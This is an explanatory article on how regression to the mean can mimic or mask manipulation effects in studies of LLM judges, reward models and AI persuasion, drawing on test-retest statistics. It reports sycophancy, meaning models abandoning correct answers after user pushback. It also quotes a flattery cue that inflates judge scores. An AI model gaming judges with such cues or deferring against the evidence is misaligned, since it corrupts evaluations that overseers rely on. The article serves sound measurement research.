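# Regression to the Mean and Real Manipulation Effects in Studies of AI Evaluators

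## What is regression to the mean, and what counts as manipulating an evaluator?

Regression to the mean is the tendency of items selected for an extreme first measurement to measure closer to the average the second time, even when nothing has acted on them. Statisticians have known of it since the 1880s. It can also affect the results of newer experiments that test whether flattery, cues or arguments change the scores AI systems give, or whether AI can change people's minds. Many of these experiments take a measurement before and after an intervention. If the measurement is noisy, part of the difference might have appeared even without the intervention.

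Suppose a language model scores 1,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and the scores average 6. A researcher takes the 100 lowest-scoring answers, which average 3, and adds one sentence to each: "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined." *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives this sentence as an example of a cue for testing bias in AI scoring. The model scores the 100 answers again, and they now average 4.2. The added sentence appears to have raised the average by 1.2 points.

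The rise alone doesn't show that the added sentence raised the scores. An answer can land in the bottom hundred because it is weak, because it was unlucky on that run, or both, so unlucky answers are overrepresented there. Luck on the second run is independent of luck on the first. If the model is moderately noisy, those hundred answers would have risen to about 4.2 without the sentence. If the model is very steady, they would have stayed near 3 without it, and the sentence would have caused the rise. The researcher would see the same two averages, 3 and 4.2, in both cases. If the researcher had flattered the model in the top hundred answers instead, a noisy model would have made flattery seem to lower scores.

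### Who or what does the evaluating

In this field, a judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. Judges are popular because they cost less than human annotators and often agree with them. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two widely used tests of chat assistants, compare models using judges' verdicts. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) points out that the people who run these tests typically treat a verdict as a stable property of the answers. If a stray sentence or some pushback can change the verdicts, a model can rise in a ranking without getting any better.

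A reward model gives an answer a numerical score for quality. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models as stand-ins for human preferences, typically built by fine-tuning a language model. Developers use them to train other models and in best-of-n sampling, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A flaw in a reward model can do more harm than a wrong ranking, because training pushes a model toward whatever the reward model overrates.

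In persuasion experiments, the evaluator is a person. Participants rate how much they agree with a claim, read an AI-written text or talk with a chatbot, and then rate their agreement again. Researchers run these studies to learn how much AI could shift public opinion. People's ratings also fluctuate, so regression to the mean applies to them too.

### The classical score model

Classical test theory, which grew up around educational and psychological testing, splits every observed score into two parts:

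X = T + E

X is the score on one occasion, T is the item's lasting score, and E is noise. Psychologists call T the "true score", which is misleading because T need not be correct. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define it as the average of the observed scores over repeated measurements. For a judge, T is the average score it would give the same answer over a great many repetitions. E averages zero over those repetitions and is uncorrelated with T.

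Reliability, written r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between items:

r = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

At r = 1 there is no noise. At r = 0 there is nothing else.

The regression formula follows in a few steps. Score every item twice, so that X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, with noise of the same size on both runs and no link between one run's noise and the other's. The two scores then have only T in common, so their covariance is Var(T). The best straight-line prediction of the second score from the first has a slope equal to that covariance divided by Var(X₁), and this ratio is r. Both runs have the same mean m, so the line passes through the point (m, m):

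E[X₂ | X₁ = x] = m + r(x − m)

With m = 6 and r = 0.6, an answer that scored 9 has an expected second score of 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 7.8. For an answer that scored 3, it is 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 4.2, the number used in the invented experiment. An answer that scored 6 is not expected to change. In general, the expected change is (1 − r)(m − x), so its size grows with the noise and with the distance from the mean. With a steadier judge, at r = 0.9, the answer that scored 3 would be expected to rise by only 0.3.

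These are averages over many answers with the same first score, so a single answer may move further or in the opposite direction. The straight line is also an assumption. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, warns that the model does not specify the shape of the relation between observed and lasting scores. The line is exact when T and E both follow normal distributions, but approximate for whole-number scores on a ten-point scale.

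Brennan also states that the noise averages zero in any group of items that wasn't chosen by its observed scores. The researcher in the example chose the group by its scores. The answers that scored 3 have lasting scores averaging 4.2, so their noise averaged −1.2 on the first run. On the second run it averages zero, so their mean score rises by 1.2 through the change in noise alone. Across all 1,000 answers, the mean stays at 6 and the spread stays the same, because the high scorers fall as the low scorers rise. A researcher who added flattery to every answer and compared the two overall means would not have to worry about regression, though other things might still have changed between the runs.

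An r of 0.6 is plausible for a judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.77 for two small OpenAI models over 50 repeated trials. But a judge's reliability varies from task to task, because Var(T) depends on the answers. If a judge's noise has a variance of 1, r is 0.6 on a mixed pool of answers whose lasting scores have a variance of 1.5. On a pool of closely matched answers where that variance is 0.25, the same noise gives an r of 0.2, and an extreme first score loses four fifths of its distance from the mean.

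Zhu (2026) demonstrates this dependence by simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu held a judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how widely the answers differed in quality, and the reliability coefficient went from 0.01 to 0.68. That coefficient measures consistency across checklist items, whereas the r above measures consistency across runs, but the spread in answer quality affects both in the same way. A reliability figure taken from another benchmark can therefore give a badly wrong correction.

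### Galton and the regression fallacy

Regression to the mean got its name from research on heredity. Galton's 1886 paper, *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, reported that adult children deviated from average height by only two-thirds as much as their parents did. The pattern also held in reverse, with the parents of unusually tall or short children deviating by only one-third as much as their children. Children do not cause their parents' heights, so the pattern does not require a cause that moves families toward the average.

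The regression fallacy is the mistake of attributing a change between two measurements to something that happened between them, when selection alone would produce that change. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulated blood pressure in 1,000 people who received no treatment. Among the 285 with high first readings, mean blood pressure was more than 2 mmHg lower at the second reading. If a doctor had given an ineffective treatment and remeasured only those 285, the same drop would have made the treatment appear to work.

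The same thing happens in real repeated measurements. *Errors of Measurement* (Bland, 2017) gives the pulse rates of 185 students, each measured twice in one class by different observers. The mean was about 73 beats per minute both times, but students whose first reading was between 55 and 65 averaged 66.2 on the second. If their first readings averaged 60, the regression formula gives a reliability of roughly 0.56 (calculated here from Bland's figures).

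### Noise and stable error

An evaluator can be wrong about an item in two ways. It can err differently on each run, or it can make the same mistake every time. Write Q for the score an answer deserves and B for the evaluator's stable error about it. Then T = Q + B, and an observed score is Q + B + E. Score the same text twice and subtract:

X₂ − X₁ = E₂ − E₁

Q and B both cancel. A judge that always scores a wordy answer two points too high will do so again next time, so only the noise changes the score.

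Stable error therefore does not lower reliability. Lee and Harris treat rater bias as a threat to validity, meaning whether the scores measure what they should, and note that bias which varies between test takers would, if anything, raise a reliability coefficient. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the same point about language models, whose scores can be reproducible and still wrong. Zhu's judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, may be an example. When marking short science answers against checklists, it accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected 0.1% of those present, and 25 of its 85 errors fell on five of the 130 checklist lines. Errors this lopsided look like consistent leniency, but Zhu's figures come from a single scoring of each answer, so they don't show how many of the errors would recur.

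Whether an error counts as noise or as stable error depends on what the researcher allows to vary between repetitions. Lee and Harris state that there is no universally correct definition of a repetition. One researcher might rerun an identical prompt, while another might reword the instructions or swap the order of the answers. An error that looks stable when the prompt is identical can vary when either of those changes is made.

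This matters most for judges that run at temperature 0, the setting that removes nearly all randomness from a model's choice of words. Such a judge may return the same score every time for the same text, but its scores may still regress to the mean, because part of its stable error may depend on the exact wording. Adding any sentence changes the wording, so that part of the error may change too. Answers picked for their low scores could then score higher after an irrelevant remark about the weather. A manipulation study therefore needs a measure of reliability that covers everything that changed between the two scorings except the content of the cue.

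### Manipulation as a causal effect

Flattery manipulates a judge if the judge gives the same answer a different score *because of* the flattery. The comparison is between two scores for one item, with and without the cue:

effect on item i = E[Xᵢ with the cue] − E[Xᵢ without the cue]

The averages are taken over the noise, so a single pair of scores cannot establish the effect for any one item. Recent definitions account for this. *Inside the Unfair Judge* defines scoring bias as *systematically* different scores for inputs that differ only in irrelevant surface features. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) counts a judge as cue-invariant if changing the cue changes neither its distribution of decisions nor the measurable properties of its explanations.

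The first score of a selected group is a poor substitute for the "without" term, because selection has already tilted it. Go back to the bottom hundred, and suppose the researcher flatters a random fifty and reruns the other fifty untouched. The flattered answers average 4.7 on the second run and the untouched ones 4.2. The estimated effect of the sentence is 0.5 points, where a before-and-after comparison would have given 1.7. Regression lifted both halves equally, so it drops out of the difference. (An untouched rerun is the simplest comparison and not always a sufficient one, as the temperature-0 judge shows.)

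When an evaluator gives verdicts instead of scores, the matching quantity is the excess change, which is the rate of change under manipulation minus the rate in a matched condition without it. If 20% of verdicts flip after a challenge and 15% flip without one, the challenge accounts for 5 percentage points. Dutta and Moharir define "persuasion susceptibility" as the probability that a verdict changes after a challenge, without subtracting the control rate. This makes little difference in their experiments, because verdicts almost never changed in the control conditions, but with a noisier judge the same measure would count noise as persuasion.

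Comparing answers that happen to contain a feature with answers that lack it does not isolate the feature's effect, because the answers may also differ in other ways. Reber and colleagues give the example of a reward model that seems to give lower scores to negative sentiment, when the negative answers in the data just have more typos. They define an attribute's effect as the expected change in reward when only that attribute changes. To estimate it, they ask a language model to rewrite each answer with the attribute changed. Since rewriting also fixes typos, they then have the rewrite rewritten to change the attribute back, and compare the two rewritten versions so that both have gone through the same process.

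To count as susceptibility, a change in verdict must be caused by a cue that *should not* affect the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and to change it when a minimal edit alters that quality. A judge that lowers a score after someone points out a real error is working correctly. Susceptibility is harder to identify in people, because changing one's mind after a good argument is not a defect, and a persuasion experiment can measure what caused the change without establishing whether the person should have resisted.

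The same dispute has already arisen in research on human opinion. In a popular design for studying conformity, participants rate the attractiveness of faces, see how a group supposedly rated each one, and later rate the faces again. Their second ratings shift toward the group's. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, ran this procedure on 13 students, but the computer never displayed the group ratings it generated. The students' second ratings still shifted toward the group's. Faces they had first rated high tended to get a lower group rating, and faces they had first rated low tended to get a higher one. The students' second ratings of both moved back toward the middle, and so toward the group's. Once Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating, the effect disappeared.

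That showed the design could produce apparent conformity without any real influence, but not that the earlier findings were entirely an artifact. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, randomly assigned 54 students either to see the group ratings or not to see them. Ratings moved toward the group's in both conditions, but significantly more among the students who had seen the group ratings.

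## How often do AI evaluators change their verdicts when nothing has changed?

Correcting for regression to the mean requires measuring the evaluator's noise. In published studies, the rate at which language-model judges change their verdicts between unchanged runs ranges from about 1 in 800 to about 1 in 7. The rates differ partly because the judges differ and partly because researchers defined "unchanged" differently.

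### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random, with a temperature setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. An AI judge that writes out its reasoning can therefore reason differently on each run and reach a different verdict. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much of the run-to-run variance comes from this random draw. Twelve judges marked 977 Brazilian school essays on a 1,000-point scale, three times each, at temperature 0.7. Eleven of them also marked 125 essays at temperature 0. The draw accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance, depending on the judge.

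Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but a judge on a rented server may still give different results. Computers round their arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that more precise number formats reduce these differences but may not eliminate them. Rounding makes results vary between runs only if the order of addition changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and their software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same prompt can then produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other requests the server is handling. As *LLM-42* (2026) describes, these differences build up until one changes a token, and everything the judge writes afterwards depends on that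 token. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt software that avoids the problem.

The order of the answers matters too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. When nothing changed between runs, between 1.1% and 8.1% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. Swapping the two answers changed between 2.0% and 38.0% of verdicts, though some of those would have changed without the swap. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from its majority verdict 1.1% of the time, so two unchanged runs could differ on up to 2.2% of items, and its swap rate of 2.0% may be entirely noise. For GPT-4o mini, two unchanged runs could differ on at most about 12% of items, so order must account for at least 26 of its 38 percentage points (both calculated here from the published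 rates). Researchers can detect a preference for the first answer through reruns only if they shuffle the order between runs.

Rewording the instructions can also change a verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions and two judges, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The new prompt mostly affected questions that were already borderline, so some of the five changes may be due to chance.

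Finally, a provider can change the model it offers under a given name. Sunkavalli had every judge rescore 12 fixed essays during the study to catch this, and one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped responding because its provider had withdrawn it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) imitated a subtler change, which is harder to notice, by keeping the judge model the same but telling it to pick the lower score whenever it was undecided between two. Anyone who saw only the scores could conclude that the answers had got worse.

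### Two repeated-trial studies

The most intensive reruns are in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the majority verdict. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because a minority of questions produced most of the instability. Each judge had eight questions above 20% and at least eight that never varied. The maximum was 56%, for GPT-4.1 mini on a reasoning question. (A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. The commonest verdict on that question came up in 44% of runs.)

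The paper takes 13.6% to mean that one comparison in seven changes on a rerun, which is probably too low. If 86% of runs favour one answer and 14% favour the other, two runs disagree 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Because some questions are less stable than others, an average of 13.6% implies that two runs disagree on between 14% and 25% of questions (calculated here).

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested the usual remedy of fixing the judge's version and setting the temperature to 0. Four judges on Google's cloud platform each scored ten models' answers ten times on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard's 500 difficult user prompts, two runs disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 9.7% on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, the judges scored each answer separately,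 and the higher-scoring model in a pair changed between runs in 0.7% to 14.7% of first-turn comparisons.

Here too, all the changes came from a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed roughly 40% of the time. This rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons were unstable. The share of unstable comparisons depends on the number of runs, because an eleventh run can produce a different verdict on a comparison where the first ten agreed.

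| | *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Ayyagari |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Two small OpenAI models | Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models |
| Temperature | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs of answers | Closely matched | Ten models against an older GPT-4 (two benchmarks) |
| Order of answers | Random | Fixed |
| What counts as a change | A run departs from the majority | Two runs differ |
| Average rate for pairwise verdicts | 13.3% and 13.9% | 0.13% to 9.7% |

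Temperature explains much of the gap. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated its comparisons at temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The paper attributes the remaining changes to the servers, but if those runs also shuffled the order of the answers, some changes could be an order effect. Verdicts on one question still split evenly at temperature 0, as they would if the order was shuffled and the judge always preferred the first answer. The choice of answers also matters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* deliberately paired answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, whereas many of Ayyagari's comparisons probably had a clear winner.

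Ayyagari's rates may also be too low, because the provider could have returned stored responses to repeated prompts. That would make a judge look more consistent than it is, and it could partly explain Haiku's figure. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget available, which could have raised or lowered its rate.

Noise in single verdicts largely cancels out when a study averages over a benchmark. Gemini put the same models in its top three and top five on all ten runs, but Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the uncertainty in average scores across ten reruns of a GPT-4o mini judge was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. Averaging removes less of the noise when a manipulation study counts changed verdicts or selects close ones.

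### Why a small error can give a low reliability

The two judges' reliabilities in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 0.58 and 0.77, are intraclass correlations, a standard estimate of r from repeated numerical scores. Both are mediocre by the usual conventions, even though repeated scores for the same answer were fairly consistent, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale.

Reliability was low because nearly all the answers were good. Pooled over both judges, the variance was 0.36 from noise and only 0.44 from differences between questions. If the lasting scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given a reliability of 4 / (4 + 0.36) = 0.92 (calculated here).

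### Other judges and other versions

Rerunning one judge captures only a small part of the variation in scores. Sunkavalli traced 60% of the variance in essay scores to the essays and their topics, 8% to rerunning, and 32% to the choice of judge. About half of that 32% came from some judges scoring more harshly overall; the most lenient judge averaged 219 points above the harshest. Most of the rest came from judges disagreeing about particular essays. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap for ratings of emotional-support conversations, where the noise between judges was about 15 times the noise between two runs of the same judge.

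Taking more votes from one judge doesn't fix this, because the votes tend to share the same errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested repeated voting with a small Qwen3 model on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. Going from one vote to five raised the model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A new version of a judge can behave much like a different judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average scores shifted by at least 19 points in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125.

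Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separated the effect of a new version from run-to-run noise. They had the old and new versions of three openly available judges each score the same research proposals twice. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The two Gemma versions agreed with their own reruns at 0.70 and 0.82, but with each other at only 0.51. For Qwen the drop was smaller, from about 0.7 to 0.61. Changing the version altered the top 30% of proposals more than a rerun did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Two runs of the old Mistral version agreed at only 0.34, so much of Mistral's apparent version effect was noise.

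The direction of these shifts was unpredictable. The newer Qwen was more lenient than its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations.

### Before-and-after studies run months apart

A researcher might score a set of essays in March, add flattery to them, and score them again in September. If the judge changed from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 in between, the average score could fall by 133 points even if flattery has no effect. Comparing averages over the whole set guards against regression to the mean, but not against a change of judge.

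Changing the judge also makes regression stronger, because scores from two judges correlate less than two scores from the same judge. Sunkavalli's variance figures imply a correlation of about 0.91 between two scorings by the same judge and 0.72 between scorings by two different judges (calculated here). An essay that first scored 200 points above the average would be expected to lose about 19 points of that lead with the same judge and about 55 with another, on top of any difference in severity. Versions of one model may score more alike than judges from different companies, so the loss between versions could fall between these two figures. Scoring the original and altered essays afresh, at the same time and with the same judge, avoids both problems.

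### Where reliability statistics mislead

Rerunning a judge costs money, but classical test theory offers statistics that need only one scoring. Zhu computed three of them on the verdicts of the Haiku judge described earlier, then on the correct verdicts. A statistic that measured the judge's accuracy would have a perfect value on the correct verdicts, but none of the three did.

The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures whether answers that satisfy one line of a checklist tend to satisfy the others:

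KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of lines, pⱼ is the share of answers credited with line j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula does not separate the judge's contribution from that of the answers. It gave 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. The match was partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered within particular questions and answers. Independent errors at the same rates would have given about 0.470.

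The dependability index, Φ(λ), is the ratio of the lasting scores' squared distances from the pass mark to those of the observed scores. It lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to mistake for the probability of a correct pass or fail. With a pass mark of five lines out of ten, the judge made the right decision 92.8% of the time, but the index was 0.60 and the correct verdicts scored 0.54.

Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten checklist lines as a sample from a larger set and estimates the probability that the decision would match one based on the whole set. It therefore counts chance differences in which lines made it onto the checklist as error. At the same pass mark, it was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the correct verdicts. None of the three statistics gives the rerun reliability needed to correct for regression to the mean.

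High reliability in actual reruns can also mislead, because a judge can repeat itself almost perfectly and still be easy to manipulate or unable to tell good work from bad. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had the highest rerun agreement on JudgeBench, at 0.979 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), yet swapping the order of the answers changed 36.7% of its verdicts. Zhang and Yang's newer Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score and a fixed rule broke the ties, so its top 30% changed by only 2.7% between runs.

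### What range to expect

Two runs of a 2026 AI judge comparing two answers at temperature 0 in a fixed order might plausibly disagree on anywhere from almost none to about 10% of items. The rate can approach 15% when the judge scores each answer separately and the verdict comes from comparing the scores. A rate of 14% to 25% is plausible when the answers are closely matched, their order is shuffled and the temperature is 1, though that estimate is based on two small, older models. Under any of these settings, the verdict on an individual close call can be close to 50/50. Numerical scores can realistically have reliabilities from about 0.6 to above 0.9.

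None of these figures can safely be assumed to hold in another set-up. Sonnet 4.5's rate nearly doubled between Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and the Mistral judge that gave almost every proposal the same score still distinguished good code from bad. Suppose a study finds that a cue changed 8% of verdicts on AlpacaEval. The cue would explain nearly all of those changes if the judge were Haiku, whose rerun rate there was 0.24%, but Sonnet 4.5 changed more verdicts than that (9.7%) when simply rerun.

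## How can scoring the same items twice imitate manipulation, or hide it?

Noise causes little error in a study that compares averages over a whole set of answers. It causes far more when the study's design depends on the first measurement. Researchers sometimes retest only the answers that scored low at first, count only the verdicts that were initially correct, or argue against whatever the judge first chose. With any of these designs, a manipulation that does nothing can appear to have a large effect.

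A constructed data set shows how large the effect can be. A judge scores 1,000 answers. The scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.7, and their reliability is 0.6. The judge also compares each answer with a rival, choosing A if it prefers the answer and B if it prefers the rival. It always chooses A in 300 comparisons, always chooses B in another 300, and chooses A half the time in the remaining 400, which are near-ties. The numbers are calculated from the formulas and don't come from a real judge, so they are the averages that many simulated runs would approach. The example ignores the ends of the scale, which cause separate distortions.

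### Testing only the low scorers

Suppose a researcher adds a cue and then rescores some of the answers. The cue either has no effect or raises every score by 0.5.

| Answers rescored | First average | Second average, inert cue | Second average, working cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.50 |
| Lowest 100 | 3.02 | 4.21 | 4.71 |
| Highest 100 | 8.98 | 7.79 | 8.29 |
| Highest 500 | 7.36 | 6.81 | 7.31 |

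As in the earlier flattery example, an inert cue seems to raise the lowest scores and lower the highest. Among the 100 highest-scoring answers, regression outweighs the effect of the working cue, so the cue seems to lower scores by 0.69 points. Such a study lacks the inert-cue column. A control group can supply it, and *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* also recommends data from a period in which nobody intervened.

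This kind of selection can happen without anyone planning it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes systems in which a judge scores a draft, and only drafts below an acceptance score go back to be revised and scored again. Every draft with two scores therefore started with a low one. A developer who compared the two scores would see an improvement even if the revisions were worthless. The study's own experiment avoids this problem because the low score that the judge is told came from an earlier evaluation is drawn at random, so it is unrelated to the answer's quality.

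Researchers can also select items after collecting the data. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* lists both entry requirements and subgroup analyses based on a cut-off score as causes of regression to the mean. A researcher might add the inert cue to all 1,000 answers, find no overall change, and then report that it "helped weak answers". The lowest-scoring 100 would appear to support that claim just as well as if the researcher had tested only those answers.

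### The same problem with verdicts

With verdicts, the noise depends on each item's probability of getting verdict A, written pᵢ. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) calculates pᵢ from the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible verdict tokens. Repeated runs can also provide an estimate, and they are safer for a judge that reasons before deciding, because its token probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

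Two independent runs on item i go from A to B with probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and from B to A with the same probability. Test-retest disagreement, D, is the average over all items of the chance that the two runs differ:

D = mean of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For a near-tie, that chance is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. In the constructed set, 400 near-ties and 600 settled comparisons give D = 20%.

Half of the disagreements go each way. If a is the share of first verdicts that are A, then on an untouched rerun:

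share of A verdicts that become B = D / 2a

share of B verdicts that become A = D / 2(1 − a)

The constructed set is balanced, with 500 A verdicts and 500 B verdicts, so the share that changes on the second scoring is 20% for both. Of the 500 B verdicts, 300 are settled and 200 are near-ties, and 100 of those near-ties come out as A the second time. A researcher who added an ineffective argument for A to those 500 comparisons before the second scoring could report that it persuaded the judge in 20% of them. In a study of near-ties alone, the figure would be 50%.

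When one verdict is more common than the other, the rarer one looks easier to change. If 80% of first verdicts were A and D were still 20%, half of the B verdicts would become A on a rerun, but only 12.5% of the A verdicts would become B. An argument with no effect would then seem four times as persuasive when it favored A as when it favored B.

### Counting only verdicts that were right at first

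Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to give way when a user disagrees, often start from questions the model answered correctly. This makes sense because a model that abandons a wrong answer may be improving, but the selected questions include some that the model got right by luck.

Suppose the judge in the constructed set is right about 540 of its 600 settled comparisons and, on each run, about half of the 400 near-ties. It gets 740 verdicts right on the first run. On a second run with nothing changed, accuracy is still 74%, but 100 of the 740 correct verdicts become wrong (13.5%) and 100 of the 260 wrong verdicts become right (38%). A researcher who had inserted a misleading argument that had no effect between the runs could conclude that it corrupted 13.5% of the correct verdicts. The same argument would seem much better at correcting the judge than at misleading it.

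*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures an "abandon rate", the share of initially correct answers that the model no longer gives after a suggestion. If the model had guessed some of those answers, part of the abandon rate would come from guesses that were right the first time and wrong the second by chance.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, because a pooled rate can shift just because the model initially got more of the questions wrong. Separate rates solve that problem, but each still contains noise. In the constructed set, 13.5% of right answers become wrong and 38% of wrong answers become right with no manipulation, and those are the figures to subtract from the rates measured with manipulation.

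### Always arguing against the first verdict

To test whether arguments can change a judge's verdicts, a researcher might argue for B whenever the judge first chose A, and for A whenever it first chose B. Even if the arguments have no effect, 200 of the 1,000 verdicts in the constructed set still change. All 200 change to the answer the researcher argued for, because it is the only alternative, so noise looks like persuasion. Dutta and Moharir, who ran an experiment of this kind, note that reversing a verdict and moving toward the target are the same event in this design. If a coin toss had decided which answer to argue for, 100 of the 200 changes would have gone toward that answer and 100 away from it.

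These figures assume that the second run is independent of the first. In a conversation, the judge can see its earlier verdict and may stick to it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this on 240 short moral stories by asking models whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. They sampled 21 answers per story to find each model's usual verdict. Then they replayed conversations in which the model had already answered and asked again. Without any pushback, the models changed their answers much less often than they would have in independent runs. The formula for D can overstate the noise in answers to a follow-up question, so the better comparison is the same conversation without the pushback.

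Even that comparison has a problem when the first answer was unusual for the model. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations containing a model's own minority answer, the one it gave in fewer than half of the samples. When the user confidently disagreed with that answer, nine of ten models switched back to their usual verdict 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often than without pushback. The wording of the user's line made little difference, though agreeing with the model made a switch less likely in eight of the ten. The pushback did trigger those switches, but Huang and Zhang conclude that a switch rate measured on minority answers mostly reflects regression toward the model's own distribution of answers, not deference to the user.

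Noise and real manipulation effects are both larger in close calls, so whether an item was a close call doesn't show which of them caused a change. For one line of pushback, Huang and Zhang found an effect almost 40 points larger on stories where a model's samples were divided than on stories where all 21 agreed, after subtracting the changes that occurred without pushback.

Social psychologists ran into a similar problem with a design from the 1950s in which participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Ratings of the chosen item tend to rise and ratings of the rejected one tend to fall, which researchers took as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the procedure with preferences that never changed,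 and the ratings still moved apart. Two items with the same noisy rating are rarely liked equally, and the choice tends to reveal which one the person prefers. The second ratings then reflect a difference that was there from the start. The artifact was strong for close choices and barely noticeable for easy ones, the same pattern that the theory of choice-induced change predicted for the real effect. A judge that gave two answers the same score, picked one and then rescored both could produce similar results.

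### "Low scores rose and high scores fell"

Noise alone creates a negative correlation between an item's first score and its change. Write V for the variance of the scores, which is the same on both runs when nothing has acted on them. Then:

Cov(X₁, X₂ − X₁) = rV − V = −(1 − r)V

Var(X₂ − X₁) = V + V − 2rV = 2(1 − r)V

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

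−(1 − r)V / √(V × 2(1 − r)V) = −√((1 − r)/2)

The correlation is −0.45 at r = 0.6, −0.22 for a steadier judge with r = 0.9, and −0.71 if the two sets of scores are unrelated. A standard significance test compares a correlation with zero, which is the wrong comparison here. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) recommend testing against the value expected when nothing has happened.

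Medical researchers have made this mistake with real treatments. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, describe trials of blood-pressure drugs in which patients with the highest initial readings improved the most. Researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the relationship disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

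A cue could really pull scores toward the middle, for example by making a judge reluctant to give extreme marks. The spread of the second scores would then shrink, whereas it stays the same with noise alone. Suppose a cue moves every lasting score in the constructed set 40% of the way toward 6. The standard deviation of the second scores falls from 1.7 to 1.33, and the correlation between first score and change goes from −0.45 to −0.68. The lowest 100 answers rise to 4.9, compared with 4.2 under noise alone.

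Goldsmith and colleagues give a real example from stroke patients, whose arm movement often recovers in proportion to what they lost. Among the patients classed as recovering in three data sets, the variance of the later scores was 39%, 7% and 13% of that of the first scores. Measurement noise of constant size would have left the variance unchanged. A limit at the top of the scale can also reduce the spread, so they tested a model in which everyone improved by the same amount up to that limit. This model predicted the later scores less well than proportional recovery did.

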